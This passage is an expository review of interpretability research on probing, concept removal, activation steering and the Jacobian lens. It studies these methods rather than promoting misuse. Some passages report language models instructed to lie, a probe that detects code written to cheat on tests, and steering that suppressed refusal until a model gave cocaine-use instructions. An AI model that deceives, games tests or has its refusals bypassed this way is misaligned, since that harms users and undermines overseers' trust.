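3. trained a new probe on what remained, removed its directions too, and continued until a new probe did hardly better than always naming the most common part of speech;
4. passed the edited activations to BERT's last step and counted how often it still predicted the right word.

Removing a direction *w* of length 1 means subtracting the activation's component along it:

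*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *w*) *w*.

Removing many directions of any kind damages a model, so the researchers also removed the same number at random for comparison.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Words right before | Words right after | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 kinds) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
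| Whether a phrase starts here | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

BERT's last step seems to depend on information about parts of speech but not about where phrases start, even though a probe can detect phrase starts far better than chance. The bottom row is the weakest evidence, despite showing the largest effect, because erasing grammatical relations removed 738 of the activation's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random was almost as destructive.

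In these tests BERT could see the words it had to predict. When the words were hidden, removing part-of-speech information lowered its accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while removing information at random lowered it to 54.6%. Accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and", and "say" instead of "of". A model without part-of-speech information would make such mistakes, so they are better evidence that BERT uses this information than the overall drop is.

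The layer where a concept is easiest to read also may not be the layer where it matters most. When words were hidden from the model, removing part-of-speech information did some of its greatest damage around layer 3, but probes could read that information accurately only towards the end of the network.

### Two conditions for a fair test

For the result to mean anything, the removal has to be complete, so that the model can't get the concept from what is left. It also has to be selective, meaning that it spares everything else. (This is a different sense of "selectivity" from Hewitt and Liang's, which compares a probe with its control.)

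Many studies remove only the probe's own direction, and *Refit the Probe* shows why this usually leaves some of the information behind. Suppose an activation holds the same fact twice, as (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, *y*), and a new probe can read the second copy just as well. If the model also reads the second copy, its answers don't change, so it seems not to use the fact even though it does.

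This happened in small networks that had to keep track of a running result, such as whether a count was odd or even. They lost less than 5% of their accuracy when one direction was removed, but new probes were nearly always as accurate as before. The next test removed directions until new probes failed or 100 of the 128 dimensions were gone. In nine of ten combinations of task and network type, the networks then lost 78 to 98% of their accuracy above chance, compared with under 4% when directions were removed at random. In one training run, though, a network still solved its task after new probes had fallen to chance. The network may not have depended on the information at that layer, or the information may have remained in a form that linear probes can't read.

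Later layers can also recompute a concept that was removed from an earlier one. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered most of their usual accuracy. So if removing a concept doesn't change the model's behaviour, it's still hard to conclude that the model doesn't use the concept.

Failures of selectivity cause the opposite mistake. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, consider a model that predicts a person's profession. Suppose its activations have two numbers, the first for profession and the second for gender, and the model uses only the sign of the first. If profession and gender are correlated in the training data, a gender probe may point along (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). For someone whose activation is (1, 2), the component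 along the probe's direction is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, and removing it leaves (−0.32, 0.24). The first number has changed sign, so the model now predicts the other profession. An observer would wrongly conclude that the model had been using gender.

Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe can tilt in this way even when the gender number alone would separate the examples perfectly. They list amnesic probing among the methods with this flaw. Elazar and colleagues had tried to check for it by giving BERT the removed labels back and retraining its last step. This restored BERT's accuracy when they had removed parts of speech but not when they had removed grammatical relations, so in the second case they must have removed something else as well.

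Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both conditions. They gave BERT sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door", in which it should prefer "locks" to "lock" because "boy" is singular. A good edit changes how the activation represents the number of "boy" (completeness) and leaves the number of "keys" alone (selectivity). They scored both from 0 to 1, using separate probes trained on other sentences. In the last layer, the removal method from amnesic probing scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. AlterRep, which uses the same probes as the removal method but turns singular into plural, scored 1.00 and 0.72.

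The researchers' explanation is that no English sentence has a "boy" who is neither singular nor plural, so removal produces activations unlike any from real text, whereas the swap corresponds to a real phrase, "the boys with the keys". The low score may partly reflect the checking probes, which were not trained on such activations. The model had not encountered them in training either, so its behaviour after a removal is also hard to interpret. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same two measures to Llama-3-8B and reports perfect completeness for a new editing method.

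### Effects that need a second look

An edit can change the answer by a route the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) studies patching along a direction, which means copying an activation's component along that direction from one run into another. Suppose two prompts produce the activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and no later part of the model uses the first number. The second number could change the answer, but it's 0 for both prompts.

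Suppose we now patch along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, copying from the first prompt into the second. The second prompt's activation becomes (0, 1). Its second number is no longer 0, so the answer changes. The edit has activated a pathway that was dormant for both prompts, but the changed answer makes the diagonal look like the direction in which the model stores the difference between them.

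Patching the whole activation reveals the problem, because replacing (−1, 0) with (1, 0) has no effect. Makelov and colleagues found a real example in a task where a model chooses between two names. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patching one direction in an MLP reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the entire MLP changed it by only 8%. Searching for the direction with the largest effect makes such cases more likely. Makelov and colleagues think that edits to the residual stream are less prone to the problem.

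An experiment can also show that a model uses a direction while contradicting the explanation that led researchers to test it. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a small language model at a stage of training when it picked the right one of two names only 31.7% of the time. One possible cause was a direction that encoded whether a name had appeared before. Removing this direction lowered accuracy to 29.0%, and subtracting four times as much lowered it to 23.0%, while doing the same with random directions made almost no difference. The model therefore depended on the direction, which wasn't the cause of the errors.

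### A truth probe taken apart

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of a truth probe's direction affect the model's answers. They gave Gemma-2-9B true and false statements about topics such as cities and inventors, told it to answer incorrectly, and let it reply only "True" or "False". Their probe used Bürger's method, which separates truth from negation, and had an AUROC of 0.98 at layer 20. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of the answers, so the direction had some influence.

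They then split up the activations with an SAE of 16,384 features. This also splits the probe's score into a contribution from each feature, which depends on the feature's strength *f* and direction *d*:

*w* · *h* ≈ *f*₁(*w* · *d*₁) + *f*₂(*w* · *d*₂) + …

The researchers ranked the features by the size of *w* · *d*, which measures how closely a feature aligns with the probe. They also ranked them by how much the model's preference for "True" over "False" would shift if the feature's strength changed slightly. The top 100 features in the two rankings had 12 in common. That is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but most of the features most aligned with the probe still aren't among those the answer is most sensitive to.

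Next, the researchers removed groups of features by subtracting each feature's contribution from the activation. Removing 16 features that ranked high in both rankings changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. When the researchers ranked the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap was narrower, at 12.2% for features high in both rankings and 8.5% for those high only for the probe.

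An edit could change the model's answers just by damaging the model, so the researchers checked how often the output was still "True" or "False". It always was, but this check is easy to pass, because a model can still produce one of two words when the edit has disturbed much else. The edits were also small. Removing 16 shared features took away 5.7% of the activation's length on average, less than half of what removing the 16 most aligned features did, so the size of the edit doesn't explain why removing the shared features had a larger effect.

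When a model had been told to lie, removing 16 shared truth features made it answer "False" more often instead of making it honest. On 800 statements, the removal turned 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The shared features seem to supply evidence for answering "True". Without them, the model leans towards "False" whether the statement is true or false.

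The ratio of 86 to 4 exaggerates this lean, because the model had answered "True" 710 times and "False" only 90 times. The edit changed about 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones. The original answers also show that the model wasn't lying consistently before the edit. The experiment therefore tests what controls a one-word answer and doesn't identify a mechanism for deception.

### What the truth probe got right

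Alignment with the probe ignores how strongly a feature is active. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and a strength of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the probe's score, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and a strength of 5 adds 1.5. Tiwari and colleagues therefore also trained a filter to reproduce the probe's score from as few features as possible, which takes both quantities into account. They compared groups of 16 features:

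| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the filter | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Most sensitive for the model's answer | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the filter's features changed almost three times as many answers as removing the most aligned ones, and nearly as many as removing the whole direction. It also changed the probe's score the most. So for this probe, the features that contribute most to its score do affect the model's answers, but the probe's weights alone are not enough to find them. This conclusion is milder than the paper's title suggests.

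The weights can be a poor guide for another reason. The researchers also tried logistic regression, which fitted the training data almost perfectly with or without a penalty on large weights. But a strong penalty changed almost all of its 30 most important features. It makes little sense to ask which features such a probe relies on when the answer depends so much on a training setting.

The study covers one model, one layer and one main task, and it can only test what the SAE captures. The SAE's reconstructions missed about a fifth of the variation in Gemma's activations. A second probe, trained on Qwen3-8B, detected code written to cheat on tests. The SAE captured just 26% of that probe's score. Removing features hardly affected the probe's readings on the real activations, so the researchers drew no causal conclusion from it.

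### Ranking the evidence

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that researchers often describe correlations in causal language. For example, an accurate probe for refusal supports the claim that refusal is decodable at some layer, but only an intervention can support a claim about what causes the model to refuse. From weakest to strongest, the evidence that a model uses a concept runs roughly as follows:

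1. A probe is accurate on new text. The concept, or something correlated with it, is decodable.
2. The probe also does much better than a suitable control. It's then less likely that the probe learned the task by itself, but the model may still not use the information.
3. Removing the probe's direction changes the model's answers, and removing random directions doesn't. The model depends on something along that direction, as Gemma did with the truth probe.
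4. Removing the concept so thoroughly that new probes can't find it does much more damage than random removal of the same size. The model needs something in what was removed, though it may not be the concept on the label.
5. Swapping one value of the concept for another changes the answer in the way the concept predicts, while probes for related concepts give the same readings as before. Patching the whole activation should have a similar effect, or the swap may have woken a dormant pathway.

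## How precisely can a concept be changed by steering?

Ideally, steering would change one concept in a model's output and nothing else. Researchers have to choose which direction to add, how much of it and at which layer, and a poor choice can weaken the concept's effect or disturb unrelated text.

### Strength, layer and side effect

A common form of steering replaces each activation *h* with

*h* + *a*‖*h*‖*w*.

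Here *w* is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1, ‖*h*‖ is the length of the activation, and *a* is the strength. A strength of 0.1 adds a vector one tenth as long as the activation, and a negative strength suppresses the concept. Scaling the added vector to the activation's length makes strengths easier to compare between models, but the comparison is still rough. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that a strength of 0.1 disturbed Gemma-3-12B about a hundred times as much as LLaMA-3.1-8B or Qwen3.5-9B, so they used 0.01 for Gemma.

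The best layer to steer at depends on the concept. In LLaMA, steering towards truthful answers worked best at layer 10 of 32. At layer 28 the same strength had almost no effect, although a probe there still detected truthfulness with an AUROC of 0.94. Steering towards positive sentiment was about 16 times as effective at layer 28 as at layer 4. Differences between the two tests may explain part of this contrast. The sentiment test measured only the next word, which steering at a late layer can influence directly, while the truthfulness test compared whole answers.

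The *side effect* is how much steering changes the model's predictions on unrelated text. Sadeghi and Becker took 200 neutral sentences and compared the model's probabilities for the next token without steering (*p*₀) and with it (*p*ₛ):

K = Σ *p*₀ log(*p*₀ ÷ *p*ₛ), averaged over the sentences.

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary, and K is 0 if steering changes nothing. If steering turns a 50–50 choice between two words into 52.5–47.5, K is about 0.00125. The researchers limited each direction's K to a maximum of 0.0013 to 0.0028, depending on the model and the concept. Without this limit, one direction could look better than another just because it disturbs the model more. But K measures only the change in predictions for the next token after a neutral sentence, so it can miss damage to related concepts or to longer texts.

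### An example with two numbers

A direction that detects a concept well can be nearly useless for steering. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, which average (0, 0) on texts without the concept and (1, 1) on texts with it. Within each group of texts, the two numbers vary independently, and the first varies much more (variance 4) than the second (variance 0.25).

The mean difference is (1, 1). If the values follow bell curves, dividing each entry by the variance of the corresponding value gives the best linear probe, (0.25, 4). This probe relies almost entirely on the second value because it is the more reliable sign of the concept.

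Now suppose the model's output depends only on the first number. The table shows how far a push of length 1 moves it. The table also includes a compromise direction, computed by adding the average variance, 2.125, to both variances before dividing.

| Direction | AUROC as a probe | Change in the first number |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe, (0.25, 4) | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Compromise, (0.16, 0.42) | 0.86 | 0.36 |
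| Mean difference, (1, 1) | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Matching the mean difference would require pushing about 11 times as hard along the probe's direction. This would move the second number by more than 20 standard deviations, to a value the model never normally produces.

If the output depended only on the second number, the probe would be the better steering direction, with a change of 1.00 compared with 0.71. An AUROC measures only detection, which depends on how the activations vary, while steering depends on what later layers do with them.

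### The best probe and the best steering direction

Sadeghi and Becker tested whether real models show the same split. They built a family of directions,

*w* ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ,

where Δμ is the mean difference, Σ records how the activations vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix, so λ is added to every variance as in the compromise above. A small λ gives a direction suited to probing. A very large λ swamps the differences between the variances, which leaves the mean difference. With thousands of dimensions and fewer examples than dimensions, Σ has no inverse, so some λ is necessary even for a probe.

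The researchers tested 14 directions from this family on two concepts. For truthfulness, they measured how much steering raised the probability of a true answer relative to the most probable false one. For sentiment, they gave the model the start of a customer review followed by "Overall, the experience was" and measured the shift from words like "terrible" to words like "great".

The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference scored 0.60 to 0.89. The best steering directions always lay closer to the mean difference than the best probes did. The researchers then repeated the comparison at ten layers of each model with a smaller set of directions, making 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The same pattern held in 59 of them, although in four of these the range of near-best steering directions overlapped with the range of near-best probes. The exception was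 truthfulness at an early layer of LLaMA, where adding the mean difference didn't make the answers more truthful.

For truthfulness, a direction near the best probe had 21 to 64% of the mean difference's effect at the same side effect. Geometry explains most of this loss. If only the part of the push that lies along the mean difference matters, a push of the same size in a direction that overlaps with it by 0.3 has 30% of its effect. At the same side effect, the push along the probe's direction can be 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard, which isn't enough to make up the difference.

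The results for sentiment were less clear. The best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two did 27 to 56% better. But the probe was fitted to up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and the added phrase. When the researchers fitted the directions to the steering prompts, the advantage of the in-between direction disappeared in two of the three models. A direction near the best probe then had only 22 to 54% of the mean difference's effect. So the best direction for probing still differed from the best direction for steering, but which direction steers best depends on the set-up.

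These are small pushes, and the tests measured shifts in probability. A shift towards the true answer may not change which answer the model gives.

### Moving directions between models

Probing and steering directions also transfer differently from one model to another. The entries in two models' activations don't correspond, so Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit two linear maps, each predicting one model's activations from the other's.

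To move a steering direction from LLaMA to Gemma, one applies the map from LLaMA to Gemma, which converts a change in LLaMA's activations into the corresponding change in Gemma's. Moving a probe from LLaMA to Gemma requires the reverse map, which translates Gemma's activations into LLaMA's terms so that they can be scored with the LLaMA probe's weights. This difference follows from Yao and colleagues' argument that a steering direction and a probe direction are different kinds of mathematical object.

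Three models form six ordered pairs, so testing two concepts on each pair gives twelve cases. A transferred probe kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. A transferred mean difference kept 44 to 93% of the steering effect, and in 11 of the 12 cases this was a smaller share than the probe kept.

This suggests that models are more alike in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed, but the evidence is only moderate. The percentages measure different things, and an AUROC near its maximum can barely fall even when the loss is real. On a scale without that limit, the probes kept 65 to 79% and did better than steering in 9 of 12 cases. The maps also predicted activations less accurately on texts about truth and sentiment than on neutral text, so errors in the maps may explain some of the lost steering effect. Nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive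 by the study's preset criteria.

### Why the same push can work in one sentence and fail in another

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain why even a good steering direction has uneven effects. They measure a concept by the total probability of words that express it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. For a small push, the change in this probability is approximately

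capacity × responsiveness × alignment.

- *Capacity* measures how unevenly the push changes the scores of likely next tokens. A push that raised every score by the same amount would have no capacity, because the probabilities would stay the same.
- *Responsiveness* depends on how probable the concept's words already are. If their total probability is *q*, responsiveness is √(*q*(1 − *q*)). This is 0.5 when *q* is 50%, but only 0.01 when *q* is 0.01%.
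- *Alignment* is the correlation between the changes in score and the concept's words. If it is negative, the push makes those words less likely.

The researchers tested this on 50 concepts in four models, using mean-difference directions. Low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, compared with cases where all three factors were high. With low alignment, steering could suppress the concept it was meant to promote.

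Alignment can differ between tokens in the same prompt. In "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", a push towards *green* has an alignment of 0.88 at the word "green" and 0.14 at the last token. Although the last token has the highest capacity, Shafran and Geva calculated that a small push at the word "green" would raise the final probability of "green" 3.2 times as much as one at the last token.

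They also calculated which direction would best promote a concept in each of several contexts. In most of the models, the directions for the same concept in different contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. A fixed steering vector is therefore a compromise between quite different directions.

Steering also mostly raises the probability of words that the context already supports. As long as the text stayed reasonably fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to the 2.5% of tokens that had been most likely before steering. In a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that 2.5% is 3,200 tokens, which still leaves many possible words. But the restriction helps explain why stronger steering often ruins the text before it produces an unlikely word.

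These results led Shafran and Geva to build *causal probes*. They found the 128 directions along which activations had the most capacity, averaged over many texts, and trained a probe that could use only those. The probe can't gain accuracy from a direction that predicts the concept but barely affects the output.

Causal probes scored 17% (Llama) to 118% (Gemma) higher than ordinary probes in steering tests that rewarded both the concept and fluent text. Their median accuracy at detecting concepts was 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for ordinary probes. Much of what an ordinary probe relies on therefore seems unnecessary for detection and unhelpful for steering. However, causal probes often steered no better than the mean difference, which is much simpler to compute. Their main advantage is that the same direction can both detect and steer a concept fairly well.

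### Steering hundreds of concepts

In February 2026, Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues published a much broader test of steering in *Science*. It covered 512 concepts of five kinds. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* lists these as fears (of marriage or buttons, for example), experts, moods, favourite places and personas (such as Ada Lovelace).

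To find a direction, the researchers ran prompts with and without the concept through the model and trained a recursive feature machine on the activations. This method fits a predictor, measures which directions in activation space change its predictions most, then refits it with more weight on those directions. After several rounds, the direction with the most weight becomes the steering direction. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026), this took less than a minute per concept on a single graphics processor and used fewer than 500 examples.

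The steered models answered as conspiracy theorists, translated Python code into C++ more accurately and, when the researchers suppressed refusal, gave instructions for using cocaine. Larger and newer models were easier to steer. The researchers could test only models with downloadable weights, not closed models such as Claude.

They also used their directions for monitoring, building classifiers that detected hallucinations and toxic text more accurately than language models that judged the output directly. One method can therefore supply useful directions for both steering and monitoring, even if no single direction is the best at both. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) supports this with 11 further tasks. Directions from recursive feature machines worked for both purposes, while directions from ReFT, which trains an edit to the activations directly, were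 unreliable for monitoring.

In a follow-up with the same 512 concepts, *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) found that the results can depend heavily on the seemingly minor choice of which token to take activations from. The prompts with a concept began with a prefix such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage", and all the prompts ended with the same few formatting tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, taking activations from one of these formatting tokens gave a success rate of about 75% for fears, while taking them from another gave about 10%. For moods, the first token gave 73% and the second gave 99%.

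To solve this, the researchers used the token with the most attention to the prefix at each layer, which raised the average score from the original study's 49.3% to 78.2%. The original method also gave every prompt with a prefix the label 1 and every other prompt 0, but a prefix about a fear of snakes should matter more for "What is your greatest fear?" than for "What color is the sky?". Replacing the 1 with the amount of attention to the prefix raised the score to 94.8%. In Llama-3.1-70B, however, the new labels lowered the score from 83.0% to 72.5%, and they were slightly better than the old ones only with three times as much data.

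In some of the examples, a direction captured too general a concept. The researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B towards a fear of mushrooms and asked what form a fear would take if it visited the model in its sleep. With the old labels, the model described a snake with glowing eyes, so that direction had evidently captured fear in general, not fear of mushrooms. With the new labels, it described a mushroom with a wavy, fuzzy cap.

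For each concept, the researchers asked the steered model five questions at several strengths, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer fitted the concept. The scoring was generous because a question counted as a success if the answer fitted at any strength. If each of six strengths had an independent 40% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 95% of the time. Answers at neighbouring strengths aren't independent, but a score of 94.8% still doesn't show how reliable any one strength is. The scores also don't include a side-effect measure like K.

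### Errors that steering doesn't correct

Most of the 512 concepts affect a model's manner or point of view. Correcting its mistakes by steering seems to be much harder. Liu (2026) tested this in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, using Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions. Liu focused on questions that the model answered correctly in at least six of ten attempts, and called its wrong answers to them "overthinking" errors. These errors might seem easy to correct by steering, since the model could already reach the right answer.

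A linear probe distinguished overthinking errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, modestly better than the 66.7% from always guessing "other". A probe that distinguished overthinking errors from correct answers was more accurate, at 81.5%.

Liu then tried 29 versions of fixed steering on 1,273 questions, varying the direction, the layer and the strength. None reliably improved accuracy. The version aimed at specific kinds of error lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, and pushing along the direction all the errors shared lowered it by 12.1 points. The code seems to have worked, because it could steer refusal. Steering also changed 38 to 56% of the answers in the runs Liu examined in detail, so the pushes weren't too weak to have an effect.

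One likely reason is that the direction for overthinking errors was about 88% the same as a general direction separating wrong answers from right ones. Removing it lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference on average. The model may need this direction to reason correctly, or it may use overlapping directions for other parts of the task.

A more basic difficulty is that a fixed vector pushes every prompt in the same direction. That can make a model refuse, but correcting exam answers requires pushing some questions towards A and others towards C. In Liu's experiment, the steered answers shifted towards a single option. A small nonlinear network that could adapt the push to each activation raised the score by 2.8 points, correcting 140 answers but making 104 correct ones wrong.

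The information was more useful for deciding when to trust the model. When Liu used a probe for correctness to pick the 60% of answers most likely to be right, accuracy on those was 72.3%, which was 5.5 points higher than on the full set.

Sadeghi and Becker found a similar limit when they steered three models towards "I don't know" on factual questions. They called an error uncertain if the model rarely repeated it when asked again, and confident if it nearly always did. Steering turned an additional 18 to 44% of uncertain errors into "I don't know", but only 2 to 5% of confident ones, where caution is most needed. It rarely produced the right answer, even for questions the model sometimes got right, and random pushes produced it about as often. So steering can make a model more cautious without helping it recall the fact.

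### Steering compared with asking

Ten alternative prompts didn't reliably reduce the errors in Liu's study either. For ordinary concepts, however, few methods work better than a written request. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, compares ways of detecting concepts and of getting a model to express them. According to Liu's summary of its results for Google's Gemma-2 models, the mean difference was best at detecting concepts, but prompting was better at getting the models to express them than every method of steering through activations.

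Sparse autoencoders did poorly on this benchmark, which raised doubts about whether their features were useful for steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, attribute part of the problem to the choice of features. When they used examples of each concept to select and label features, steering worked nearly as well as LoRA, a common way to retrain a model by adding a small number of weights. This is only a partial defence of autoencoders, because the method needs labelled examples, and a main attraction of autoencoders was that they didn't need any.

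It makes sense that prompting does well, because a prompt passes through the whole model, which can produce a different change at every token and layer. A steering vector adds the same change each time, which is a disadvantage if the best direction depends on context as much as Shafran and Geva found.

Steering is more useful when a model won't do what a prompt asks, such as when it refuses a request. Radhakrishnan goes further in MIT News, saying that his team's method can activate concepts in ways that prompting can't. His claim is compatible with the *AxBench* results, because *AxBench* compares the two methods only on the concepts it tests, and prompting could still fail on others.

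### Successful steering as evidence about a concept

Radhakrishnan also says that language models "have these concepts in them, but they're not all actively exposed". If steering makes a model express a fear of marriage, this shows that later layers can turn that particular change in activations into behaviour that people recognise as such a fear. It is weaker evidence that the model has a single concept of this fear.

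The steering direction comes from prompts that already contain the instruction "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage", so it may partly reproduce the effect of that instruction. The model could follow the instruction by combining separate concepts of fear and marriage. One could test this by adding a general fear direction to a marriage direction and checking whether the combination steers just as well. If it does, the steering result can be explained without a separate concept for fear of marriage.

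Successful steering also doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction. In the two-number example, the mean difference steers well, but half of the push goes into a number that doesn't affect the output. Steering can also activate a dormant pathway, as in Makelov and colleagues' experiments. Liu cites a 2026 proof by Mishra and colleagues that steering moves activations outside the set that prompts can produce. The steered behaviour may therefore come from a state that the model never enters by itself. The evidence that the model uses the direction would be more convincing if the direction's strength without steering also predicted when the model shows the behaviour.

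Failed steering is poor evidence that a model lacks a concept. Llama-3.1-8B appeared to lack most of the fears on the list with one choice of token, but expressed most of them with another.

Precision needs a separate test, because K on neutral sentences can be low even when a push towards a fear of mushrooms also produces a fear of snakes. Few neutral sentences mention either. A better test could adapt Canby and colleagues' measure of selectivity, which checks whether an edit leaves a related concept unchanged. One could ask the steered model about mushrooms, snakes, spiders and heights, and lower the direction's score if its answers about the other three became fearful along with those about mushrooms.

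## Which unspoken steps of reasoning can be read and changed?

A probe for *France* doesn't establish whether a model uses the concept of France as a step in reasoning from the Eiffel Tower to Paris, and a researcher has to guess beforehand that France is the concept to look for. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, doesn't require that guess, because it lists words for whatever an activation contains. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They also used the directions corresponding to those words to replace one unspoken step of a model's reasoning with another.

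### From a small push to a list of words

Suppose we change one number in an activation very slightly. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the numbers in the final residual stream, at the same token and at later ones. As long as the change is small, doubling it doubles the shifts. We can therefore make a table showing how far each final number moves per unit of change in each earlier number. This table is called a Jacobian. If each activation has *d* numbers, the table has *d* rows and *d* columns.

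On a single prompt, the Jacobian reflects whatever the model is doing with a concept at that moment. In a question about legs, a push towards *spider* might mainly raise the score of "8", while in a story about a cellar it might raise the score of "cobweb". Such effects differ between contexts, so they shrink in an average over many of them. The tendency to say "spider" at some point remains. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobian for each layer over a thousand texts of 128 tokens, and over every pair of a token *t* and a token *t*′ at the same place or later:

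*J* = average of (∂ final activation at *t*′ ÷ ∂ activation at this layer at *t*).

To read an activation *h*, one multiplies it by *J*, which stands in for all the remaining layers, and then applies the model's own last step:

word scores = *U* · norm(*J* *h*).

Here *U* is the unembedding, and norm is the rescaling that the model normally applies before it. Sorting the scores gives the list of words. The product *UJ* gives a direction for each token in the vocabulary, one per row, so researchers get a direction for *spider* without collecting any labelled examples.

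Two older methods also turn activations into words. The *logit lens* leaves out *J* and applies the unembedding directly, as if the remaining layers did nothing. The *tuned lens* fits a linear map at each layer to predict the model's final output. On one prompt, the J-lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens gave fragments such as "vah" until more than halfway through the model. The tuned lens already ranked "red" first at 38% of the way through, skipping the intermediate steps because it had learned to predict the answer. The J-lens found known intermediate steps more reliably than either method on all six sets of prompts tested, although it was the worst of the three at predicting the next token.

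The J-lens's advantage over the logit lens seems to come mostly from counting effects on later tokens, since versions that count only the current token do just a little better than the logit lens. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, makes this point in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of outside reviews that Anthropic invited. He also notes that a lens built from ten texts is nearly as good as one built from a thousand, so the lens takes little compute to build.

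According to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), the averaging favours directions that affect the output, grow from layer to layer, and stay stable across nearby tokens and different contexts. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that most of the Jacobian's size comes from effects on nearly immediate output and from a few particular tokens, which it connects with concepts. It treats the rest as noise. On this account, a J-lens list mixes words the model is about to produce with concepts it is holding for later, and a reader has to tell them apart.

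### Swapping *spider* for *ant*

The directions for different words overlap, so before swapping two concepts one has to work out how much of each an activation contains. Suppose the direction for *spider* is (1, 0), the direction for *ant* is (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 0). Projecting the activation onto *ant* gives 1.8, although it consists entirely of *spider*. The researchers instead solve for the two amounts that together best reproduce the activation, which here are *a* = 3 of *spider* and *b* = 0 of *ant*. They then exchange the amounts:

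*h*′ = *h* + (*a* − *b*)(*v*_ant − *v*_spider).

The activation becomes (1.8, 2.4), which is 3 times the *ant* direction plus 0 times the *spider* direction. In a real activation, which has thousands of numbers, the part at right angles to both directions stays the same.

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers the J-lens listed *spider*, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced *spider* with *ant* at every token, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. The swap did not specify the number 6, so later layers apparently used the new animal to retrieve its number of legs.

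A swap can also change a plan. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the J-lens listed *fight*, and the model continued "Prepared to face the coming fight." Replacing *fight* with *light* changed "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned rhyme had affected the choice of the word before it. In another case, the researchers asked the model in Chinese for the opposite of "small". The J-lens listed the English words *big* and *bigger*, and replacing them with *long* and *longer* changed the answer from the Chinese character for "big" to the one for "long".

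These examples were chosen, so the researchers also ran the swap on 50 questions with one unspoken step, picking each replacement at random from the same category. A trial counted as a success only if the model's top answer became the one that fit the replacement. This happened in 54% of trials on the small model Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. Directions from the logit and tuned lenses, which Barez and colleagues describe as primarily decoding tools, changed the answers substantially less often.

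On Sonnet 4.5, swapping the unspoken step took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. If the *ant* direction simply contained a little of "6", so that swapping the animal also inserted the answer, both swaps should work at the same layers. The gap suggests that the model uses the animal before it has the number.

The same comparison came out differently when Nanda and two students built a J-lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. They found that swapping the answer worked better than swapping the unspoken step. Nanda thinks their questions were too easy, with pairs like France and Paris. A model could represent a general "Frenchness" and add a direction for capital cities to get Paris, without treating France as a separate step. If so, questions about capitals, like the Eiffel Tower sentence, are a poor test of whether a model reasons in steps.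 Questions about legs are probably better, because eight is not tied to spiders the way Paris is to France.

### 21, then 42, then 49

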